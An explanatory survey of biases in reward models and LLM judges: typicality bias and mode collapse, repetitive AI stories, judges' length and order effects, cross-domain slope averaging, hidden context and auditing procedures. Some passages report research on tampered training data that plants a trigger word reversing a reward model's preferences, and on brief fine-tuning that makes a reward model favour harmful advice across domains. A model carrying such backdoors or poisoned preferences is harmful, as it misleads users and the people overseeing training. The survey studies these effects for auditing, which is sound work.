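Annotators may favour typical text even when it is no better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and link it to psychological findings that people like familiar things and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. They model the reward that annotators' choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

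where r_true is the real usefulness of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the probability under a base model (one trained only to predict text), and ε is noise that depends on the prompt. If α is positive, annotators give typical responses a bonus.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses to a prompt had the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more typical one got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful, which raises an even chance to 59%.

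A simpler test on four preference datasets found an effect in the same direction. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 56% of pairs of Reddit summaries, and in 56% to 62% of pairs in three sets of general prompts. These correspond to target slopes of about +3 to +23 percentage points. GPT-4 labeled one of the general sets, so the results don't reflect human preferences alone.

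Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other aspects of quality. The more typical response may also be clearer or better organised, and helpfulness ratings should reflect that. The regression also did not control for length, and readers of general answers often prefer longer ones. Part of α may therefore reflect a legitimate preference for good prose or an effect of length.

*Verbalized Sampling* derives what a positive α would do to a policy. Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

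π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ matters. The table shows the effect on four equally good jokes.

| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse because the output concentrates on the mode, the distribution's most probable value. It would do little harm for a question with one right answer, but for jokes and stories, a small preference that breaks ties can eliminate most of the variety.

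The formula predicts the direction of the effect, but the estimate of α does not give its size, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. If annotators reward the average, the exponent γ for a response of n tokens becomes 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this gives γ = 1.06 for a 100-token response, compared with 6.7 under the whole-response formula.

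Typicality bias can coexist with the trade-off that Tan and colleagues found, in which higher reward goes with lower probability. By analogy, among university applicants with the same combined exam and interview score, those with better exam scores have worse interview scores, even if the two scores rise together among all applicants. Tan and colleagues' trade-off holds a similar total fixed, whereas typicality bias concerns annotators' choices between given responses.

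### The same story, many times

Current models repeat themselves from one story to the next. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a version of OLMo, an open model, five short prompts such as "Write a story". Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

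These words are rare in the texts that models learn from. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the public training data of OLMo 3. After its initial training on general text, the model was trained on 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of the preferred stories in its preference pairs and 10.9% of the stories used in reinforcement learning.

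Frequency in the data therefore doesn't explain the result. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves a small stock of safe material. They did not test this explanation.

Typicality bias doesn't explain the choice of words very well either. If training only amplified a base model's most probable choices, the stories should use names that are common in fiction. Elias could still be the most probable name when an assistant answers "Write a story", but we can't tell from the word counts. The study provides strong evidence that stories have become alike, but little evidence about the cause.

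The model may still be able to produce the missing variety. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities. Across nine models, this raised a measure of diversity in poems from 11.4% to 21.9%, with almost no change in the quality score that Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned. Gains were larger for more capable models. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for a story that it would give a probability under 10%, its stories did not become less predictable.

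Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared the similarity of two model responses to the same prompt with that of two human responses. On programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level of similarity, so some models' responses were more varied than people's. Training on more human examples brought both the overly similar and the overly varied models closer to the human level. The study covered survey answers and code but not stories, and it trained models to imitate examples rather than using preference pairs.

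Pairwise comparison also fails to capture sameness across responses. A thousand people who have never read a lighthouse story may each reasonably choose the same one over the alternative. Every choice could be right, yet a policy trained on them would give everyone the same story. The target slope of typicality in single pairs will not reveal this, so an auditor has to sample many responses to each prompt and measure how much they overlap.

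### Do judges prefer predictable stories?

The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether LLM judges reward conventional fiction. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and an LLM judge scored the stories without being told who wrote them. The table shows average scores out of 5 on four of the 11 dimensions.

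| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions and gave all of them full marks on six. Readers significantly favoured the AI stories only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge also gave lower originality and novelty scores to stories it found harder to predict, although one might expect the opposite.

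Nik Khah and Bahreini studied how models' judging changes during training. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with published copies from each training stage. Each family has a base model, a copy after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers) and a copy after direct preference optimisation (in which it learns from preference pairs). OLMo-2 also has a final copy after reinforcement learning. All seven copies wrote stories, and each then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family.

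Training made the writing more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and those from the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising. But training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When the researchers asked them which story was better and controlled for length, the estimated preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point. The upper bound of the 95% interval was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with a wide gap in predictability.

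The two studies differ in ways that could account for their results.

| | Tutone and colleagues | Nik Khah and Bahreini |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a judge score AI stories above human ones? | Does training increase a judge's preference for predictable stories? |
| Judges | One large open model | Seven copies from two small model families |
| Stories | By people and by leading models | By the small models only |
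| Format | Separate scores | Choices between two stories |
| Human ratings | For every story | None in the main experiment |

The most important distinction is between a judge's preference for predictable stories and a change in that preference during training. A judge could favour such stories from the start and not change. OLMo-2's base model did favour them slightly, by about 2 percentage points on an average pair. The judge's size may also matter, because a large judge may recognise the polish of current models' prose better than a small one.

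AI stories may be more predictable than human ones, but they may also be more detailed, and the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores. The human and AI stories were also written for different prompts, which may have given the AI stories an advantage. Tutone and colleagues therefore show that one judge overvalued AI-written fiction compared with human readers, but they don't show that predictability was the reason.

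Nik Khah and Bahreini's design has the opposite weakness. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so predictability was hard to separate from everything else that training changes. The experiment also used only ten prompts, and a length limit may have cut off many stories mid-sentence.

After training, judges asked which story was "more creative" were more influenced by length, and most were also more influenced by the order in which the stories appeared. Both base models usually judged a story more creative than a copy with its words in random order, but no trained model did so reliably. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time, yet when asked which was "better", it chose the intact story 88% of the time. An auditor can easily catch this failure by including scrambled texts in the test.

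In a follow-up, the researchers tried to create stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, made the stories less predictable but introduced contradictions. In one story, a river appeared on a map although it had not existed for centuries. Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories also yielded some that made no sense. The two researchers, who rated the stories without knowing which was which, preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might be responding correctly to coherence. Anyone who makes counterfactual pairs for typicality needs people to confirm that the less typical version is still a good story.

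### Creative writing with the obvious errors removed

WritingPreferenceBench, the test set that *Beyond Correctness* introduced, comes closer to holding basic quality constant. Twenty models responded to creative prompts, and a filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 required real creativity, while a competent but predictable text got a 2 and a formulaic one got a 1. The researchers kept a pair if its scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better.

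This rubric defines predictability as a fault, so the target slope of typicality should be negative if a model's probabilities match what annotators find predictable. An auditor could check this by computing the average log-probability of each text in the set.

Four standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The headline comparison figure of 81.8%, for reward models that write out their reasoning first, comes from one model on the English pairs.

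| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The average over all six results is 64.6%, so the advantage over standard reward models is about 12 points instead of 29. The average for standard models is uncertain because two of them have identical English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error. Reasoning did not consistently help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first, scored 68.7%. Something specific to the best reward model, such as its training data, may explain its result better than reasoning does.

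The results by genre at first look like a sign reversal. On English poetry, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored above 50% and one scored exactly 50%. On English scripts, 13 of the same 14 scored below 50%, and three chose the preferred script only 17.4% of the time. Such consistent errors suggest that the judges share a bias that often leads to the wrong choice on scripts.

The samples are too small to support that conclusion. Most of the percentages for English scripts are multiples of 1/23, so the genre probably has about 23 pairs. With so few, a handful of unusual pairs could mislead every judge. On Chinese scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored above 50%, so the genre alone can't be the cause. Length may also play a part, because the researchers matched the texts only loosely for length. The standard deviation of length was three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected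 ones.

### Fluent text with hidden faults

Fluency is useful evidence of quality when some responses are garbled. It becomes less useful as models improve, because nearly all responses are then fluent and differ in other ways. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI story full marks for fluency, so that score could not help rank them.

Nik Khah and Bahreini show how a judge can notice rough text but miss a more serious fault. They asked each of the seven judges which of two texts was the better response to a prompt. One text was always an intact story written for that prompt.

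| The other text | How often judges chose the right story |
|---|---|
| The same story with its words scrambled | 88% to 100% |
| The story's opening sentence alone | At least 95% |
| A fluent story written for a different prompt | 50% to 70% |

The judges almost always rejected visibly broken or incomplete text, but some did no better than chance when a fluent story ignored the request. Larger judges may do better, though an auditor should still include off-topic responses in any test of fluency.

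Average log-probability can miss such faults too. In three of the follow-up stories that contained contradictions, the model's surprisal was not concentrated on the sentences that caused them. Each sentence was plausible by itself, and a reader could see the contradiction only by comparing it with another. A scorer based on smoothness or typicality would be unlikely to penalize these stories.

Smoothness could also count against a text directly. A teenager's text messages, a witness's spoken account or the speech of a character who is learning English may be more convincing with mistakes in them. These examples make a reversal plausible but don't establish one. An auditor could test for it by having an editor correct the dialogue in human-written scenes and asking readers to choose between the versions. Repeating the test with technical instructions would show whether the effect of the corrections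 reverses between the two kinds of text.

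## What a scorer learns when domains with opposite signs are mixed

Developers usually train one reward model on pairs from many domains. If a feature has a positive target slope in one domain and a negative one in another, a model that does not use the prompt learns a weighted average of the two slopes. The weights depend on how much the feature varies within each domain and on the number of pairs from each, so a minority of the pairs can determine the sign of the learned slope.

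### How the slopes average

Take a scorer that uses a single feature and gives each response a score of w times the amount of that feature. It predicts that response A beats response B with probability σ(w · Δf), where Δf is the difference in the feature. Suppose the true probability in domain d is σ(b_d · Δf). Here b_d is the target slope in log-odds, like β_d in the regression for measuring slopes. If the order of the responses is random and the slopes are small, the average loss in domain d is approximately

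constant + (v_d / 8) · (w − b_d)²

where v_d is the variance of Δf. The loss is therefore lowest at the domain's own slope and rises faster in domains where the feature varies more. Training minimises the average over all domains, each weighted by its share of the pairs, p_d. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ(p_d · v_d · b_d) / Σ(p_d · v_d)

The table applies this to two domains. The larger has 70% of the pairs and a slope of +1, and the smaller has 30% and a slope of −1. The variance in the larger domain is always 1.

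| Variance in the smaller domain | Calculation | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.3) | +0.40 |
| 2.33 | (0.7 − 0.7) / (0.7 + 0.7) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.7 − 1.2) / (0.7 + 1.2) | −0.26 |

With equal variances, the scorer has the wrong sign throughout the smaller domain. If the smaller domain's variance is 4, its responses typically differ by twice as much as those in the larger domain. The scorer then has the wrong sign throughout the larger domain, even though that domain supplies 70% of the pairs.

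Slopes of ±1 are too large for the approximation to be accurate. If the differences follow normal distributions, minimising the full loss gives +0.34 instead of +0.40 and −0.08 instead of −0.26. The signs stay the same, but the sigmoid flattens out, so large differences have less influence than weighting by variance would give them.

The slope also depends on how length is measured. Two plans may differ by 300 words and two answers about a date by 10, so plans would dominate a slope fitted to word counts. Answers about dates would have more influence if the scorer responded to the ratio of the lengths. An auditor doesn't know which measure a network uses internally, so the formula is better for explaining why a slope has the wrong sign than for predicting how steep it is.

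### Why knowing the domain is not enough

A reward model reads the prompt, so it can usually tell a request for a plan from a question about a temperature. But suppose it uses this knowledge only to add a term h(x) that depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = w · f(y) + h(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so h(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts their scores, leaving w · Δf. Researchers could find that a model's internal state identifies the domain perfectly, but the model might still rank every pair without using that information.

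Reversing the sign takes an interaction, which is a term that multiplies the feature by something about the prompt:

r(x, y) = w · f(y) + u · d(x) · f(y) + h(x)

Let d(x) be 1 for factual questions and 0 for plans. The slope is then w for plans and w + u for factual questions. In the turkey example, if the thawing paragraph adds 0.8 points to the plan's score, u has to be below −0.8 for the same paragraph to lower the score of the answer about the temperature.

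In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the same argument about cancellation. Their example of an interaction is conciseness. Both summaries and creative writing have an ideal level of conciseness, but it is higher for summaries. Suppose the best lengths are 100 words for a summary and 800 for a story. Going from 200 words to 400 makes the summary worse and the story better, but going from 20 to 50 improves both, and going from 900 to 1,200 harms both. Added length has opposite effects only between 100 and 800 words, so whether a scorer needs the interaction depends on the lengths it will compare.

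### When a network can learn the interaction

A large network can represent a different slope for every kind of prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which someone has tampered with the training data so that one meaningless word in the prompt reverses the model's preferences. For a question about which US state produces the most peaches, such a model scores "California", the correct answer, above "Georgia". When the prompt also contains the extra word, the model scores "Georgia" higher.

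Ordinary training can also teach an interaction if the data isolates it. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to create prompts, each with two responses and two contexts, where a different response is better in each context. For an essay on pineapple pizza, one context specifies nutritional and historical facts and the other specifies economic effects. Without the context, neither response is better, so a model can't do well by learning an average preference.

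The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 pairs, including these reversals and some general preference data. The table shows its accuracy on new prompts.

| Form of the context | No context | With context, before training | With context, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated criterion | 51% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| A description of the user's situation | 51% | 74.9% | 96.2% |

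The model was less successful when the context conflicted with a strong general preference. Pitis and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena and told the model to rate poor responses higher. Its ratings still matched the original votes 51.8% of the time, compared with 77.2% without the instruction. A complete reversal would have lowered this to about 23%.

Most preference data is less helpful than these matched pairs. The average slope is rarely zero, and a network may already have most of what it needs to lower the loss once it has learned that average. For two domains with slopes of b and −b, equal variance v, and a share p for the smaller one, learning the interaction lowers the average loss by a further

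p(1 − p) · v · b² / 2

If v and b are both 1, this is 0.105 when the smaller domain supplies 30% of the pairs and 0.005 when it supplies 1%, so the training signal for learning the exception is about a twentieth as strong in the second case. Sampling noise is also a problem. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, a domain with a 1% share has 500, and an auditor would need about 600 to distinguish a slope of 8 percentage points from zero.

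Adding more pairs doesn't help if the responses never differ in the feature. If every medical response in the data has about the same amount of hedging, v is zero there and the labels contain no information about the slope for hedging. The network then applies what it learned about hedging in other domains.

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. They created preference labels by weighting truthfulness one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. The table shows accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data and on new pairs with a negative correlation.

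| Correlation in training | Same correlation in the test | Negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The third row is the realistic one because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution hardly fell from row to row, so an ordinary test split would not have revealed the problem.

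A network can also fail on a combination of request type and objective that it never saw in training, even if it has seen each separately. In HH-RLHF, raters judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and harmful ones for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on this data and told each model which objective applied. They then used synthetic labels from earlier research to test the models on the unseen combinations, such as choosing the more helpful response to a harmful request. All three were right just under 55% of the time. Accuracy improved when the training data included more of these combinations.

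The result matters for any dataset whose raters differ between domains. If only clinicians judge the medical pairs, for example, a network may learn their preference for jargon and apply it to questions from patients.

### Context the scorer cannot see

Sometimes nothing in the prompt indicates whether a feature makes a response better or worse. For example, a question about chest pain may not mention whether the person can reach a doctor, which affects how useful a hedge is. Without an input that separates these cases, the scorer cannot learn an interaction, so even a perfectly trained network can only learn the feature's average effect across them.

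Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context because it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its probability of beating an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives and hidden conditions. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response.

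Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while other students would rather read about something else. Suppose 20% of the students are low-income, and mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to them and −1 to everyone else. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But the answer with the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

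Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are, because different sets of values can produce identical votes.

Researchers demonstrated the effect by training three reward models on HH-RLHF: one on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both, with no indication of which objective applied to each pair. They then tested each model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

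| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Complying with the request is usually a good sign in the first set of pairs and a bad one in the second. The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness and preferred the safe answer to three quarters of the jailbreaks, so it did not simply average the two standards. It probably recognised many harmful requests from the prompt. Jailbreaks often disguise the request, which would remove the cue the model needs to apply the right standard.

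Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their models predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and the range widens when similar responses get conflicting labels. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. An auditor can treat a low figure as a sign of conflict, but it doesn't identify the feature or domains involved.

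### A cue that reverses at test time

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) studied a reversing cue in image recognition. They trained a network to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

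| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

With ordinary training, the network relied mostly on colour because colour predicted the label better than the digit did. When the link between colour and label was reversed, the network did far worse than guessing. A later paper, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), reduced the problem to two yes-or-no inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour. With ordinary training, the model in this version was wrong 90% of the time after the reversal, as a rule based only on colour would be.

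Invariant risk minimisation seeks a representation of the data for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In practice, it adds a penalty if scaling all the network's outputs up or down would reduce the error in any one environment. Colour fails this test because its ideal weight differs between the 80% and 90% sets. It had the same sign in both, so the difference in strength was the only warning that it might be unreliable. Similarly, a feature whose target slope varies widely between known domains may well have the opposite sign in a new one.

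However, the method would give the wrong answer if it were applied to one slope shared by two domains. If the target slopes are +1 and −1, then for any nonzero w, scaling the scores up or down would reduce the loss in at least one domain. The penalty would therefore push the scorer to ignore a feature that, unlike colour, carries real information in both domains.

The interaction between length and domain stays constant across the domains. If a network learns a feature that rises with word count for plans and falls with it for facts, that feature has a slope of +1 in both, so an invariance penalty does not discourage it.

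In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) divide features into two groups that don't overlap, those that determine true quality and spurious ones such as length and tone. A feature whose meaning reverses between domains fits neither group. They also note that methods such as invariant risk minimisation need labels for the spurious features, which preference datasets rarely have.

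*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) lets true quality depend on the question and answer together, which allows for interactions between them, but it too treats length and formatting as spurious. Part of its training data pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. This can teach a model to ignore length when neither answer is relevant, but not which length is better when both are.

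### Transfer between domains

The pooled-slope formula describes a scorer that ignores the prompt. Real networks don't ignore it completely, so experiments are needed to measure how much training on one domain changes their scores in another.

One sign of interference comes from *RM-OPD* (2026), which studies reward models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. Training such a model on a mixture of three specialist domains lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, from 59.4% to 58.1%. Training a separate specialist for each domain and then combining them raised chat accuracy to 61.0%. The differences are small, and the comparison does not show which features caused them.

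Puri and Prakash (2026) report much stronger transfer in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They took a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained it further on 1,000 pairs from one domain, either medical or financial advice. Each of these pairs had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. They then tested the retrained models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. The original model preferred the sound answer in every new pair. The table shows how often the retrained models preferred the harmful answer.

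| Test domain | After medical pairs | After financial pairs | After politeness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home and DIY safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |

A thousand pairs from one domain were enough to reverse the model's preferences in the seven others. The last column is a control, for which the researchers used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and labelled the politer one as preferred. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. The first model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points after either kind of harmful training, so the benchmark captured little of the change.

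The change happened in two steps. First, further training made the internal states from which the model computes its scores much more alike for sound and harmful answers. The angle between them fell from 27.6° to about 4°, including in the control, and the average gap in score shrank from 37 points to about 3. Then, only with the harmful training pairs, a further shift of about a degree made the harmful answers score higher than the sound ones.

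Length and hedging are unlikely to explain the reversal, because in both harmful training sets the preferred answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones and contained almost the same number of hedging words. The models seem to have learned something about the content of the advice. What they learned was narrower than a general preference for harmful answers, because their accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell by 7 to 11 points but did not reverse.

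The control was trained to prefer politer answers, which were also 29% longer than the rejected ones and had 37% more hedging words, although the researchers had not set out to reward length or hedging. Across the 799 test pairs, the correlation between the difference in hedging and the difference in score rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. About seven eighths of those pairs came from domains other than medicine, so a feature that merely accompanied the preferred answers in one domain may have influenced rankings elsewhere. This may be partly why the control preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs, since the harmful answers in the test contained more hedging. The politer answers were also less specific and more reassuring, which may be another reason.

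Hedging's correlation with the score differences may have risen mainly because the differences due to everything else shrank, not because the model gave more points for hedging. The standard deviation of the score differences fell from 13.3 points to 2.3. If we treat the two rank correlations as ordinary ones, one standard deviation more hedging went with about 0.9 points before training (0.07 × 13.3) and 0.6 points afterwards (0.26 × 2.3).

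The experiment also doesn't show that a scorer carried the wrong sign into a domain where hedging has the opposite meaning. Puri and Prakash reported a single correlation across all eight domains and did not measure how the target changed with hedging in any of them. Politeness, length and hedging also increased together in the control, so any of them could have caused the change. Separating their effects would require training the scorer on pairs that differ only in hedging, then testing it on counterfactual pairs from each of the other domains.

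## Testing a reward model or judge domain by domain

An auditor can test how a scorer treats a feature by having it score two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. Running this test separately in each domain shows where the scorer's preference conflicts with what readers want. Researchers have published several such tests, but most report one result per feature, pooled across domains.

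### The procedure

1. **Write the pairs.** In each domain, take responses that the policy wrote and make a second version of each with more of the feature. Include right and wrong responses, and change the feature by a similar proportion in every domain.
2. **Check the rewrites.** Measure the feature in both versions, and have people confirm that the facts, the final answer and the tone stayed the same.
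3. **Score both versions.** A reward model scores each one separately. An LLM judge should see each pair twice, with the order swapped, using the same prompt that it will have in practice.
4. **Estimate the scorer slope in each domain.** This is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature, minus the percentage in which it prefers the other. Put an interval around it.
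5. **Compare it with the target slope.** Ask the domain's own readers or experts to judge the same pairs.

Step 5 requires verdicts on the same pairs because the target slope for naturally written responses can differ from the slope for rewrites. For example, readers who prefer longer plans because they include more steps may still reject a rewrite that only adds words, in which case a scorer that also rejects it is correct.

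Suppose an auditor makes 200 pairs from quick factual questions and 200 from requests for plans. Each pair has a shorter and a longer version. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Domain | Scorer chooses the longer version | Readers choose the longer version | Scorer slope | Target slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick facts | 62% | 40% | +24 | −20 |
| Plans | 58% | 80% | +16 | +60 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | +20 | +20 |

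With 200 pairs, the 95% interval around each percentage for quick facts is about 7 points either way. The scorer's true rate is therefore probably between 55% and 69%, and the readers' between 33% and 47%. One interval is entirely above 50% and the other entirely below it, so the scorer has the wrong sign. (The intervals around the slopes are twice as wide, because a slope changes by two points when the percentage changes by one.)

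The scorer correctly prefers longer plans, but too weakly. The two faults cancel in the average, so the scorer's average preference for length exactly matches the readers'. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the scorer treats length correctly.

Matching rates can hide disagreement within a domain too. If the scorer and the readers each choose the longer version in 40% of pairs, but their choices are independent, they will disagree on 48% of the pairs. The auditor should also report how often the two disagree on the same pair.

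### Checking what the rewrite changed

A language model asked to change one feature may change others, or may fail to make the requested change. *Judging the Judges* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 short answers, but 16 came out shorter than the originals, so the study had to score each verdict by the actual lengths.

Two versions of a response can differ in more than length, as an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues shows. The short version says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions exercising for at least 30 minutes a day and a drop in cortisol, and it uses more technical language. A scorer that prefers the longer version could be rewarding the length, the added facts or the jargon.

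The double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues use removes a different source of error. Suppose the original has a typo, and the model that lengthens it also corrects the typo. If the researchers compared the original with the longer version, they would attribute the effect of the typo to length. They instead compare the longer version with a second rewrite that shortens it again. Both have the correction, so it can't affect the comparison. This method doesn't remove side effects of adding the feature itself. If the first rewrite adds a fact about cortisol and the second deletes it, the two versions still differ in content as well as length.

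Zhou and colleagues used a second model to catch rewrites that go too far. For each stylistic feature, such as length or assertive wording, they started with 500 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one over the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the rejected response and reduced it in the preferred one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the altered pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it agreed with the original human choice. Of the 500 pairs for each feature, 291 passed for length and 351 for assertive wording.

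The filter may have rejected some pairs because Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the human label from the start. It also removes pairs in which the extra length misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs are probably easier for similar judges. Having people check a random sample would avoid this problem.

### Testing both better and worse answers

Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse response in each pair, then counted how often a judge that had ranked the original pair correctly switched to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in 66% of these pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11%. However, a judge that penalises length could do well on this test, because its bias pushes it towards the better response.

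*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* pads the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while all five LLM judges from 2026 penalized it despite instructions to ignore length. If the researchers had padded only the worse answers, this penalty would have looked like robustness to padding.

Some of the newer judges' verdicts may have been reasonable, because both answers in these pairs reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity. Padding can make an answer less clear.

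In the same study, the placement of an invented citation had a large effect on eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Median accuracy was 66% without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better answer had one. In both cases, the citation made the models less likely to choose the answer that had it, but a test with citations only on worse answers would have shown an improvement.

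LLM judges also change some verdicts by chance. When the researchers sent the same prompts twice, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on one of the two sets of questions. If a judge like this changed 12% of its verdicts after a rewrite, about 3 percentage points would be due to the feature. The researchers therefore subtract the chance rate and call an effect a bias only if its 95% interval lies entirely above 5 percentage points.

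### RM-Bench: three styles in four domains

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, introduced a test set that crosses style with correctness in chat, code, mathematics and safety. It has more than 1,300 prompts, each with a better and a worse response:

- In chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and people checked both.
- In code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o responses and used software tests or an answer key to pick a right one and a wrong one.
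- In safety, the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

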